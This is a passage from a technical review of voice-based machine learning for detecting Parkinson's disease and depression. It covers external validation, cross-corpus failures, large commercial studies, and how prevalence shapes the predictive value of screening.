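| Repeating "pa-ta-ka" | 0.91 | 0.75 |
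| Holding an "ah" | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Reading sentences | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Results differ greatly between the corpora, even though both contain Spanish speech. On NeuroVoz, the held vowel was almost useless for detecting early disease. Each figure is the best result from three networks, so a network chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

Zhong and colleagues tested the same networks on patients at all stages to measure the effect of disease stage. For sentence reading, all three networks had an AUROC about 0.10 higher for this group than for early patients. The other tasks gave mixed results, and for some networks early disease was no harder to detect. The networks performed better on average for women than for men in every task, although earlier studies had found the opposite. With only about 15 early patients of each sex, the sample is too small to tell whether sex makes a difference.

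Zhong and colleagues also found that, with the number of speakers held constant, training only on early-stage patients helped with syllables and vowels but not with sentences. Adding more patients generally helped, whether they came from later stages or from a separate Dutch collection. Lack of variety among speakers may therefore limit these networks more than mixing disease stages does.

*Parkinson's Disease Detection Based on Running Speech Data From Phone Calls* reports more favourable results from everyday conversation. The study tested its models on a further 63 people whom clinicians had assessed, 39 of whom had early Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.84 for English speakers, 0.93 for Greek and 0.83 for German. These estimates are based on an average of only about 21 people per language, so the differences between languages mean little.

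All these patients had already been diagnosed, up to five years earlier, so a model's good performance on them does not show that it can detect Parkinson's disease before diagnosis. Testing that would require recordings of people in the prodromal stage, when the disease has begun but its typical movement problems have not appeared. People with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams, would be a natural group to study because most of them eventually develop Parkinson's disease or a related illness. Investigators could record their speech, follow them for years and check whether the recordings predicted who became ill.

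### Comparison with expert listeners

A network could be valuable if it detected signs that specialists miss. *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection* describes a listening test with three neurologists and four speech-language pathologists, all experienced with Parkinson's disease. They judged 64 clips of up to 30 seconds from the Quebec corpus, half in English and half in French, and gave a reason for each judgement. The network used a frozen part of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, with a small classifier on top. Its training data excluded everyone who appeared in the clips.

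Whisper did about as well as the experts overall. The investigators grouped the clips by the main reason that the experts had given and calculated F1 scores as percentages:

| Experts' main reason | Experts | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Voice quality | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| Rhythm and melody of speech | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Choice of words | 47.0 | 40.0 |

The experts rarely gave choice of words as their reason, so the last row is based on very few clips. Whisper had a clearer advantage with patients aged 53 to 62, mild cases, women and spontaneous speech. Several experts found it hard to judge people speaking a second language, because hesitations could come from the language or from the disease. Whisper performed about equally well on first and second languages.

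If these advantages are real, they would be most useful for young patients and mild cases, which doctors find difficult. But the paper's margins of error cover only the variation from repeating the training and drawing different experts' answers, not the uncertainty from using only 64 clips. An accuracy of 77% on that many independent clips would have a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 86%, and the interval for any subgroup would be wider.

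Whisper's classifier also had the advantage of training on other recordings from the same corpus, so it could rely on shortcuts, while the experts had to rely on what they knew from their own patients. In a clinic, the experts would also see how the patient walks and moves, ask about the history and observe the response to medication. The clips came only from people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls, so neither the experts nor Whisper had to distinguish Parkinson's from essential tremor or atypical parkinsonism.

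## Tests on new corpora and larger populations

Investigators train and test most voice models on recordings from the same corpus, which gives the models an advantage they would not have in a clinic. External validation removes this advantage. In it, investigators test a finished model, with its cut-off fixed, on people whom someone else recruited and recorded separately from the training corpus. Any test within the training corpus is internal validation.

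A speaker-independent split is still an internal test, because the test and training speakers came through the same clinic or advertisement, used the same microphones and were labelled in the same way.

Few studies test their models on external data. Of the 69 Parkinson's studies that Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues reviewed, 28 used cross-validation within a corpus, 25 used a fixed split, and nine used external or federated validation. In federated training, several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging recordings, so some of those nine studies may not have tested the finished model on data from a new source.

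If investigators retrain their model on part of a new corpus, the test shows whether their method works there, but not whether the model works without retraining, which a clinic buying a finished product needs to know.

### Two depression systems on other corpora

Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two published depression systems with near-perfect results at home and applied them, unchanged, to other corpora. The first uses only text and comes from CMDC, a corpus of Chinese interviews. A pretrained language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, a simple classifier converts these into a probability, and the average over all questions decides the label, with a cut-off of 0.5. In cross-validation on CMDC, with no participant in both training and test data, the system had an F1 score of about 0.95 and an AUROC of about 0.98. Elsewhere it did much worse:

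| Test corpus | Language | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, Hamilton score of 8 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, 17 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, 24 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

The macro-F1 values fit a system that gave everyone in each test the same answer. If a model does this for *n* people and *k* of them belong to the class it names, its macro-F1 is *k*/(*n* + *k*). E-DAIC has 275 participants, 86 of them depressed, and 86/(275 + 86) is 0.238, so the system almost certainly labelled everyone there depressed. On PDCH, the three values fit a system that labelled all 62 people "not depressed", with 9, 35 and 50 of them below the three cut-offs. If so, macro-F1 rose from 0.127 to 0.446 only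 because stricter definitions of depression made "not depressed" the right answer for more people. The MODMA value also fits a constant answer, if 13 of the 36 people belonged to the class named.

The second system comes from the Italian ANDROIDS corpus and has separate branches for sound and text. The sound branch combines convolution with an LSTM, and the text branch is a language model pretrained to recognise sentiment in Italian. Together they reached a macro-F1 of 0.955 at home. That figure is not for sound alone, so it cannot show exactly how much the sound branch lost by moving. These are the AUROC values on other corpora:

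| Test corpus | People | Sound | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 78 | 0.768 | 0.288 | 0.630 |
| PDCH | 62 | 0.625 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| E-DAIC | 275 | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.524 |
| MODMA | 36 | 0.482 | 0.378 | 0.425 |

Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge that an Italian language model is unlikely to work on Chinese or English, so the text column is little evidence about text in general. The sound column is more informative. The result on CMDC is well above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.89, even though the speakers were Chinese and the model was trained only on Italian speakers. On E-DAIC the interval is about 0.44 to 0.59, and even the upper end is too low for the model to be useful. The failure might be due to E-DAIC's questionnaire labels, but the sound branch did no better on MODMA, which has clinical diagnoses. That comparison is weak because it includes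 only 36 people.

### Lost ranking and misplaced cut-offs

A model can fail on a new corpus because its scores shift or because it no longer ranks depressed people above others. A new cut-off can fix only the first problem. For example, if a different microphone lowers every score by 0.3, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But a depressed person who would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.4 and falls below the cut-off, unless the cut-off is also lowered by 0.3.

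The text system from CMDC had both a misplaced cut-off and poor ranking. Everyone on PDCH scored below its cut-off, and everyone on E-DAIC scored above it. Its ranking on PDCH was at or below chance under the two stricter definitions. On MODMA, its AUROC of 0.672 suggests that some of the ranking survived, but the 95% confidence interval, about 0.48 to 0.86, includes chance. The sound branch from ANDROIDS still ranked people fairly well on CMDC but not on E-DAIC. A misplaced cut-off may also partly explain why Menne and colleagues' model flagged 32 of the 39 people at a second clinic.

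Choosing a new cut-off requires labelled recordings from the new site. A clinic that uses recordings from 50 depressed people to set a cut-off for 80% sensitivity could still miss that target by about 11 percentage points either way. If one patient in ten is depressed, the clinic would have to record and assess about 500 patients to find those 50. It would also have to repeat the work after changing its microphones or questions.

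### Parkinson's models across corpora and languages

Parkinson's models also do worse on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. In *On the inter-dataset generalization of machine learning approaches to Parkinson's disease detection*, Hireš, Drotár and colleagues (2023) tested a convolutional network and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, on hand-crafted features. They used Czech, Colombian and Italian recordings and a fourth dataset, RMIT-PD. According to Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues, accuracy within each dataset was above 90%. Hireš and colleagues call the results on new data, and even on a mixture of the datasets, "very unsatisfactory". Since the older method, XGBoost, also failed, the problem is not limited to deep learning.

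Veetil, Sowmya and colleagues (2024) report a similar comparison in *Robust language independent voice data driven Parkinson's disease detection*. They split sustained vowels from Spanish and Italian speakers into frequency components and trained a deep network on the components.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 90% to 95% |
| Other language | 65% to 80% |
| Independent dataset with realistic recording conditions | Up to 63% |

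A held "ah" contains almost no language, so most of the drop in performance between Spanish and Italian probably comes from microphones, rooms and differences between the patients. The even lower result under realistic conditions supports this, as do the large drops Kopar and colleagues found when the noise changed but the language did not. Veetil and colleagues conclude that their method can lead to a robust model that works in any language, but this is hard to reconcile with the 63% result.

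One possible remedy is to train on several corpora at once, but the network may then learn to recognise each corpus and apply a separate rule to it. Ibarra and colleagues saw this in their networks, whose internal representations formed one cluster per corpus. They tried to prevent it with domain adaptation, using adversarial training meant to remove information about the corpus rather than the speaker.

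Three kinds of neural network were first trained on a German collection of voice disorder recordings, then retrained for Parkinson's disease, with a speaker-independent split at both stages. The table shows the accuracy of one of these, a one-dimensional convolutional network, on syllable repetition.

| Test speakers | Trained on the same corpus only | Trained on all four | All four, adversarial training |
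|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian Spanish | 71.7% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Castilian Spanish | 79.0% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| German | 56.1% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Czech | 74.8% | 66.8% | 72.8% |

For this network, most of the gain came from having more data, especially for the German speakers. The other two networks lost accuracy on average when trained on all four corpora. Adversarial training raised accuracy in 14 of the 24 comparisons across the three networks, two speech tasks and four corpora, and lowered it in nine. The average gain was just over one point. Accuracy typically varied by more than ten points across the ten rounds of cross-validation, so a gain that small could easily be chance.

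Adversarial training removed the clusters, which suggests that the networks represented the corpus less clearly than before. But all four corpora supplied both training and test speakers, so the experiment does not show how well the networks would perform on a fifth. Ibarra and colleagues describe their networks as independent of corpus and language. Testing that claim would have required training on three corpora and testing on the one left out.

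Repeating a method on a second dataset is not necessarily external validation. *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks identify Parkinson's disease from spectrogram images* follows up a study in which 40 patients and 41 controls held an "ah" in telephone voice messages. The investigators applied the same method to smartphone recordings from 188 patients and 210 controls in mPower. The average AUROC was about 0.97 on the telephone recordings and 0.94 on the smartphone recordings. But they trained a new network for each dataset, on a random 70% of its recordings, and tested neither network on the other dataset.

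A network trained on one of these datasets might well have failed on the other. Telephone lines carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and the basic pitch of most voices is lower than that. In a classifier based on hand-crafted features, pitch was most useful for the smartphone recordings, and finer details of the spectrum were most useful for the telephone recordings. The paper also cites Carrón and colleagues, who classified patients accurately within mPower and within their own collection but failed when they trained on one and tested on the other.

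These two results are surprisingly high, even for internal tests. In the telephone study, the patients averaged 67 years of age and the controls 48. The gap was only about three and a half years in the mPower sample, but random forests and logistic regression reached AUROC values of no more than 0.70 on those recordings. Schwab and Karlen's convolutional network had scored 0.53 on held vowels from a larger mPower sample. One of the spectrogram study's investigators also listened to the selected mPower recordings and excluded the noisy ones. Cleaner data might explain part of the difference between the mPower results, but hardly all of it.

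*Physiological classification of Parkinson's disease severity using multimodal speech biomarkers* (2026) describes a network that combines convolution with Mamba, a newer method for processing sequences. The network was built to sort speakers into five classes of severity, but the study also evaluates it on a second corpus, NeuroVoz, where the task is to tell patients from controls. Accuracy was 92.3% and the AUROC was 0.96. Investigators can get a two-class answer from a five-class network by merging its classes, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training a new final classifier on NeuroVoz speakers. If they trained a new classifier, the result would count as internal validation of that classifier, which could also use the seven-year age gap between patients and controls in NeuroVoz to tell them apart.

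### Depression in large samples of volunteers

Companies have tested depression models on far more people than any academic corpus contains. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) report on a product from the American company Kintsugi. Three of the five authors worked for the company and held shares in it. The US National Science Foundation funded the study.

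The investigators recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them five dollars each. Participants used their own devices to fill in the PHQ-9 and to answer the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Of 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 did not meet the eligibility criteria and 6,574 supplied unusable audio, which left 14,898. The study reports this total most prominently, but the investigators trained the model on 10,442 of these people and tested it on the other 4,456.

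The network gives each person a score between 0 and 1. The tool reports signs of depression for scores above 0.5631, reports none for scores below 0.4449, and recommends further evaluation for scores in between. About 20% of people (920) scored in between. Among the remaining 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% confidence interval 69.0% to 73.5%) and specificity was 73.5% (71.5% to 75.5%), measured against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

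These figures would be lower if the tool had to classify everyone. If undecided results were equally common among people with and without depression, and were settled by coin toss, sensitivity would be about 67% and specificity about 69%. If people with undecided results were instead sent for a full assessment along with those who tested positive, sensitivity would be about 77% but specificity only about 58%.

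The tool also missed a larger share of depression cases in men than in women. Sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. Youden's J is 0.43 for both, so the tool separates depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in each sex. However, the cut-off is too high for men if the aim is to find the same share of cases in both sexes. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the network may have linked masculine voices with a lower risk of depression because depression is less common in men.

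The test included thousands of people, so chance has little effect on these results. But the test is internal, as *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) describes a 70:30 split of one sample, balanced for demographics and PHQ-9 scores. Just over 45% of participants had high PHQ-9 scores, far more than in the general population. Mazur and colleagues suggest that this may be due to recruitment through social media, or to depressed people being more willing to join such a study.

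The largest sample, collected by the London company thymia, contains recordings from 30,135 people in Britain and the United States. Norbury, Fairs and colleagues describe it in *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (2026). Participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, read a fable aloud and described their mood over the previous two weeks. Small neural networks estimate each symptom from the sound, timing or words of these recordings. A Bayesian network, which represents how symptoms and illnesses depend on one another, then combines the estimates into a probability of depression.

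Norbury and colleagues developed their model on data from 21,379 people, adjusted its probabilities on another 6,325 and ran the final test on 2,431. They collected the test data after settling the model's structure, which makes this a slightly harder test than a random split. But the website, app and questions stayed the same, so it is still an internal test.

The AUROC for depression was 0.842, calculated on 1,489 people. The study counted people as depressed only if they had a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more and a previous diagnosis of a mental health condition, and as not depressed only if they had a lower score and no such diagnosis. About 39% of the test participants fitted neither definition, which accounts for most of those left out of the calculation. They include people with a high score but no previous diagnosis, whom screening is meant to find. A definition based on symptoms alone gave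 an AUROC of 0.852, so excluding the 39% may not have inflated the result much, although that definition also picks out more severe cases.

The study's likelihood ratios compare how often people with and without depression get each result. At a cut-off of 0.5, they imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87%. The model's severity estimates correlated with PHQ-8 scores at 0.55, so they account for about 30% of the variation in those scores between people.

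Norbury and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.826 and 0.856 within every group they examined, whether defined by age, sex, ethnicity, accent, chronic illness or recording device. Guessing people's sex or telling laptops from phones therefore cannot explain the result, because a model that did only that would have failed within these groups.

A smaller French study had similar results. Riad, Denais and colleagues, in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* (2024), recorded 865 adults on their phones at home as they described how they felt and how they had been sleeping. None had a known severe psychiatric or neurological disorder. The best system used a frozen version of Whisper and had an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting a positive PHQ-9 in 131 people held back for testing. Most of the researchers worked for Callyope, whose app collected the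 recordings.

The largest Parkinson's voice sample described so far is mPower, but its patients and other volunteers differ in age, which makes high accuracy hard to interpret.

### Calls to a health insurer

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, analysed 2,007 calls between members of an American health plan and the case managers who help them organise their treatment. The members were patients talking about their own affairs, which is closer to ordinary care than paid volunteers answering a set question. Because the case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions during each call, annotators located those passages, and the investigators covered them with noise in the recordings and deleted them from the transcripts.

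The Ellipsis Health model used both the sound of speech and the words spoken. The company had trained it on other speech, then tuned it on 1,336 of the calls. For the remaining 671, the company received the questionnaire scores only after submitting its predictions. The AUROC for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72% at the threshold where they were equal. The average error was 4.06 points. The spread of scores in this group suggests that always guessing the average score would have given an error of nearly five points.

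This test is stronger than those on volunteers because most of the training data came from elsewhere and the company could not see the answers. It is still not external validation, because the tuning used labelled calls from the same insurer. The text part of the model also received the case manager's words. Case managers had heard the member's PHQ-9 answers and may have responded to them later in the call, so deleting the questionnaire may not have removed every trace of those answers. A model could pick up such responses, like Ellie's follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ, without learning anything from the patient's speech.

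Karlin and colleagues also report that the model worked equally well in calls about physical illness, where depression often goes unnoticed. They list an AUROC of 0.81 for these 110 calls and for every other subgroup, including one of only 51 people. Chance alone should have made these values differ, so the tables probably repeat the overall result. Agreement between predicted and actual scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for calls about physical illness and 0.55 for calls about mental health.

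### The null result from Bridge2AI

Sha and colleagues found almost nothing in a different kind of sample. Bridge2AI is a project that collects voice recordings from patients at five specialty clinics in North America. Patients were eligible if they had certain known conditions, including neurological, mood and voice disorders. Equipment and rooms varied. Sha and colleagues had PHQ-9 results for 773 people, of whom 100 scored 10 or more. (The two groups they list add up to 778.)

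They first looked at 11 acoustic measures that earlier research had linked with depression, such as variation in pitch and speed of speech. The correlations with depression ranged from −0.08 to 0.07. They then trained three older kinds of classifier on these measures. They also trained an LSTM on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients from a passage that everyone read aloud. All splits were speaker-independent, and the results are averages over 50 random seeds, or 20 for the LSTM.

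| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Sha and colleagues report no reliable evidence that audio can reveal mental disorders. The result is sound for the models they tried, but those models were simple and untuned. None used a pretrained speech model, because the team had access only to measurements that the project had calculated from the recordings, not to the recordings themselves. The team also lacked recordings of open conversation, though a story-recall task, which gives speakers more freedom than reading does, produced essentially the same results.

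### Why the large studies disagree

Chance cannot account for the gap. With 100 depressed people in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the best model's Youden's J runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. That is consistent with a weak signal, but not with the J of 0.45 calculated from Mazur and colleagues' results. If their undecided cases had been classified by coin toss, J would have been about 0.36, still above the interval.

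The size of the training set is a more plausible explanation. The LSTM was trained on about 540 people, of whom about 70 were depressed. Kintsugi trained on 10,442 people and thymia developed its model on 21,379, and both started from pretrained speech models. Rutowski and colleagues found that their voice model improved appreciably only with 20,000 training answers. A network trained from scratch on a few hundred people might therefore miss a real signal. In Sha and colleagues' loneliness experiment, the LSTM's J rose to 0.79 on the training data but stayed below zero on new people, as would be expected if the network had memorised the speakers.

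Word choice can also explain part of the difference. Norbury and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.783 with either sound and timing alone or the words of the mood description alone, and 0.842 with all its inputs. Asking people about their mood over the past two weeks comes close to asking the PHQ-8 questions, which cover the same period. One input to Mazur and colleagues' tool comes from a pretrained speech model, and the output of such models also carries information about which words a person used, although they describe the tool as measuring a purely physiological signal. Riad and colleagues used Whisper, which was built to recognise words. In all three studies, people with and without depression were free to say different things.

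Everyone in Norbury and colleagues' study read the same fable, which removes this difference. For sleep problems, one of the symptoms of depression, a network given only the reading had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the sound of the mood description and 0.68 for its words. Reading therefore carries a weak signal, so Sha and colleagues' choice of task cannot fully explain why they found none.

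Recruitment probably matters too, because many people in Bridge2AI have illnesses that change the voice directly. A hoarse patient who isn't depressed may sound more unusual than a depressed patient with a healthy larynx, which makes any sign of depression harder to find. Norbury and colleagues found no loss of performance in people with chronic illnesses, but these were mostly asthma, other breathing problems and heart disease. Mazur and colleagues did not record other illnesses, and Riad and colleagues excluded people with speech disorders. A family doctor's patients would fall between these volunteers and the patients of a voice clinic.

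The commercial models may also have benefited from familiar conditions, since none was tested on another organisation's recordings without some adjustment. Running one of them, unchanged, on the raw Bridge2AI recordings would be a direct way to separate these explanations. If it succeeded on the reading passage, Sha and colleagues' null result would probably be due to weak models. If it failed there but worked on free conversation with the same patients, the words or manner of spontaneous speech would be the better explanation. Failure on both would point to the patients or the recording conditions, which a team could tell apart by recording healthy volunteers and depressed people without other illnesses in the same clinics.

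## How many positive results would be correct

A voice test that kept its accuracy in a new clinic could still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because the share of positive results that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends on how common the condition is. So does the share of negative results that are correct (the negative predictive value).

### From counts to a formula

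Suppose a depression test has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85%, the pooled figures from Liu and colleagues. The table shows its results for 1,000 people if 10% of them are depressed and if 31% are, the share in the version of DAIC-WOZ that Hamza-Cherif and Settouti used.

| | 31% depressed | 10% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 310 | 100 |
| True positives | 254 | 82 |
| False negatives | 56 | 18 |
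| People without depression | 690 | 900 |
| False positives | 104 | 135 |
| True negatives | 586 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value | 254/358 = 71% | 82/217 = 38% |
| Negative predictive value | 586/642 = 91% | 765/783 = 98% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but the second column has fewer depressed people to detect and more people without depression who could be flagged by mistake. The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds because telling all 1,000 people that they are not depressed would already be right 90% of the time.

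With *p* for the share of people who have the condition, the same calculation is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / (specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*).

The calculation is quicker with odds, because a positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here the ratio is 0.82/0.15, or about 5.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 5.5 to 9, which is again 38%. A ratio near 1 means that a positive result barely changes the odds. When Hamza-Cherif and Settouti tested a model that used words, face and voice without leakage, it flagged 41% of depressed participants and 33% of the others, a ratio of 1.2. Of the participants it flagged, 36% were depressed, compared with 31% of the whole group.

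### How common depression is

*Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 13.1% of people aged 12 or over scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 in a national American health survey carried out between August 2021 and August 2023. The share fell with age, from 19.2% at ages 12–19 to 8.7% at 60 or over. It was 22.1% in families below the poverty line and 7.4% in families with incomes at least four times the poverty line.

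Fewer people would probably qualify for a diagnosis of depression than score as depressed on a questionnaire. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses* notes that questionnaires should in theory overestimate its prevalence, and *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* cites a prevalence of 8.6% for major depressive episodes in the United States.

Depressed people make up far more than 13.1% of research samples. In the 57 studies for which Maran and colleagues had this figure, they made up 45.9% of participants on average, and never less than 21%. The next table compares the positive predictive value of several models in their own test groups with the value the formula gives at a prevalence of 13.1%.

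| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Depressed in test group | Positive predictive value there | At 13.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin and colleagues, calls to an insurer | 72% | 72% | 56% | 77% | 28% |
| Mazur and colleagues, volunteers | 71% | 74% | 46% | 69% | 29% |
| Norbury and colleagues, volunteers | 60% | 87% | about 30% | 69% | 41% |
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, DAIC-WOZ | 41% | 67% | 31% | 36% | 16% |

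The model tested on insurance calls has the highest predictive value at the prevalence in its own study, but nearly the lowest at the prevalence in the general population. Norbury and colleagues consider a prevalence of 30% a reasonable approximation for British primary care because an estimated four in ten consultations there involve mental health. But 30% is probably too high for depression, since many of those consultations are about problems other than depression. Their sample also had quotas to ensure that it included enough people with a previous diagnosis.

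### How common Parkinson's disease is

Parkinson's disease is much rarer. According to *Parkinson disease*, an analysis of German health insurance records, 0.35% of the population had it in 2022. The table shows how a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would perform on 10,000 people from each of several groups. The prevalence figures come from the German records, except for the round 1%.

| Group | Share with Parkinson's | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
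|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research corpus with equal groups | 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| Men aged 90 to 94 | 3.79% | 341 | 962 | 26% |
| Everyone aged 65 or over | 1.42% | 128 | 986 | 11% |
| A round figure for older adults | 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Everyone aged 40 or over | 0.61% | 55 | 994 | 5% |
| All ages | 0.35% | 32 | 997 | 3% |

If 1% of the people screened have Parkinson's disease, eleven of every twelve people flagged do not have it. The disease is not common enough in any age group to change this proportion much. Worldwide, its prevalence peaks between the ages of 85 and 89, at about 2.8% of men and 1.9% of women, according to *Global, regional, national epidemiology and trends of Parkinson’s disease*.

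These figures still overstate how well a screening test would perform, because the German records include people who already have a diagnosis. *Incidence of Parkinson disease in North America* counts new diagnoses, which better indicate how many cases remain to be found. It reports 212 per 100,000 people a year among Americans aged 65 or over in the Medicare insurance programme, and lower rates in its other datasets. At that rate, about 21 of 10,000 people without a diagnosis would receive one within a year. If the test could already detect 90% of them, it would find 19 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. About 2% of its positive results would then be correct, or about 5% if everyone diagnosed within three years counted as a true case.

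Specificity would have to reach 99.1% for half of the positive results to be correct at 1% prevalence. If a model correctly classified all 50 controls in PC-GITA, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would extend down to 93%. A study would need more than 400 people without the disease, and no false positives, to rule out values below 99.1%.

### Severity and case mix

The formula uses fixed values for sensitivity and specificity, but both change with the people tested. Sensitivity is usually lower for mild illness, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues tested on sentences read aloud did worse on early Parkinson's disease. Specificity tends to fall when the people without the disease have hoarse voices, tremor or other illnesses, and many studies exclude such people. If both figures dropped from 90% to 80%, testing 10,000 people at 1% prevalence would give 80 true positives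 and 1,980 false positives, and the predictive value would halve to 4%. Predictive values based on studies that compare established patients with healthy volunteers are therefore usually a best case.

Sometimes, though, a test has a higher specificity in the general population than in the studies that evaluated it. In the studies pooled by Negeri and colleagues, the PHQ-9 had a specificity of 85% against diagnostic interviews, so 15% of people without major depression would score 10 or more. But only 13.1% of all respondents in the American survey did, including those with depression. The questionnaire's specificity must therefore be at least 86.9% in the general population and, by the same reasoning, at least 91.3% in people aged 60 or over. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the pooled studies tested medical patients, whose other illnesses can cause tiredness and poor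 sleep. A voice test could likewise produce fewer false positives among healthy members of the public than among hospital patients.

Measured accuracy also depends on which questionnaire the model is compared against. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* describes a voice model applied to pregnant women without retraining. On the same women and recordings, its AUROC was 0.645 against a version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale and 0.510, about chance, against the PHQ-8. The paper's explanation is that the Edinburgh scale concentrates on mood, while the PHQ also covers physical symptoms that pregnancy can cause.

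### Cut-offs and undecided results

The best cut-off for balancing missed cases against false alarms depends on prevalence. Suppose a higher cut-off changed the Parkinson's test from 90% sensitivity and specificity to 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a corpus with equal numbers of people with and without the disease, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 80%, so a researcher would reject the change. But among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, the test would give 60 true and 99 false positives, and the share of positive results that are correct would rise from 8% to 38%.

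Researchers often choose the cut-off under conditions very different from those of screening. Zhong and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 score for patients in a validation group of six patients and six controls. When half the group is ill, this rule tends to favour a low cut-off because false alarms are few compared with true cases.

The published sensitivity and specificity of the Kintsugi tool that Mazur and colleagues tested exclude the roughly 20% of people who got an undecided result. A developer can raise both figures without improving the model by widening the range of scores that count as undecided. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 people if 13.1% were depressed and undecided results were equally common among people with and without depression.

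| Result | Depressed | Not depressed | Total | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression detected | 75 | 184 | 259 | 29% |
| Further evaluation recommended | 26 | 174 | 200 | 13% |
| Signs not detected | 30 | 511 | 541 | 6% |

The published sensitivity of 71% applies to the 105 depressed people who get a definite answer. The tool flags only 57% of all 131.

### A voice test before a questionnaire or a neurologist

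In two-stage screening, a quick first test selects people for a better second one. If everyone flagged or undecided in the table above then completed the PHQ-9, 459 people would take it, including 101 of the 131 with high scores. The voice test would have avoided 541 questionnaires but missed the other 30 people with high scores. The questionnaire takes only a few minutes, so giving it to everyone would be better wherever that is practical. The case for a voice test depends on places where nobody gives the questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite an estimate that only 4% of primary care patients are screened for depression.

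A second stage raises the predictive value because it starts with a group in which the condition is more common. Suppose the pooled sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 85% held against diagnostic interviews, and 10% of people had major depression. The voice test would flag 217 of 1,000 people, 82 of them correctly. If those 217 people then took the PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, 70 of the 82 and 20 of the other 135 would test positive again. About 77% of the final positives would be correct, and the two stages together would find 70% of the depressed people.

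This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A model trained on questionnaire scores may learn to flag the same people the questionnaire wrongly flags, such as those who are exhausted for reasons other than depression. The second stage would then remove fewer false positives.

For Parkinson's disease, the second stage would be a neurologist, who would have to see 1,080 people to examine the 90 true cases, or 12 for each case. Earlier figures for the accuracy of a specialist's first diagnosis do not apply to this group. The 86% specificity, which would mean about 139 wrong diagnoses among the 990 false positives, comes from patients who already had movement problems. A neurologist would probably rule out the disease in most healthy people straight away, so the main harms would be unnecessary appointments and worry.

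### Repeating the test

A clinic might instead repeat the voice test and act only if both results were positive. This works well if the errors are independent, because a healthy person with a 10% chance of a false alarm on each test would have only a 1% chance of two. But if a naturally quiet voice, an accent or old age caused the first false alarm, it will still be present in the second recording and could cause another.

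Suppose a share *f* of a group tests positive, and the correlation between the two results within that group is ρ. Someone whose first result is positive then has a probability of *f* + ρ × (1 − *f*) of testing positive again. The table applies this formula to the Parkinson's test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, for 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease.

| Correlation | True cases positive twice | Others positive twice | Positive predictive value |
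|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 545 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 812 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second test barely improves on the 8% from a single test. The correlation for real voice tests is unknown, but Zhong and colleagues measured how much extra recordings help. Averaging over ten sentences from each speaker raised the AUROC of their three networks by 0.05 to 0.11 compared with single sentences. Averaging over three held vowels changed it by −0.03 to 0.02, which is consistent with a network making largely the same errors on every vowel from a speaker.

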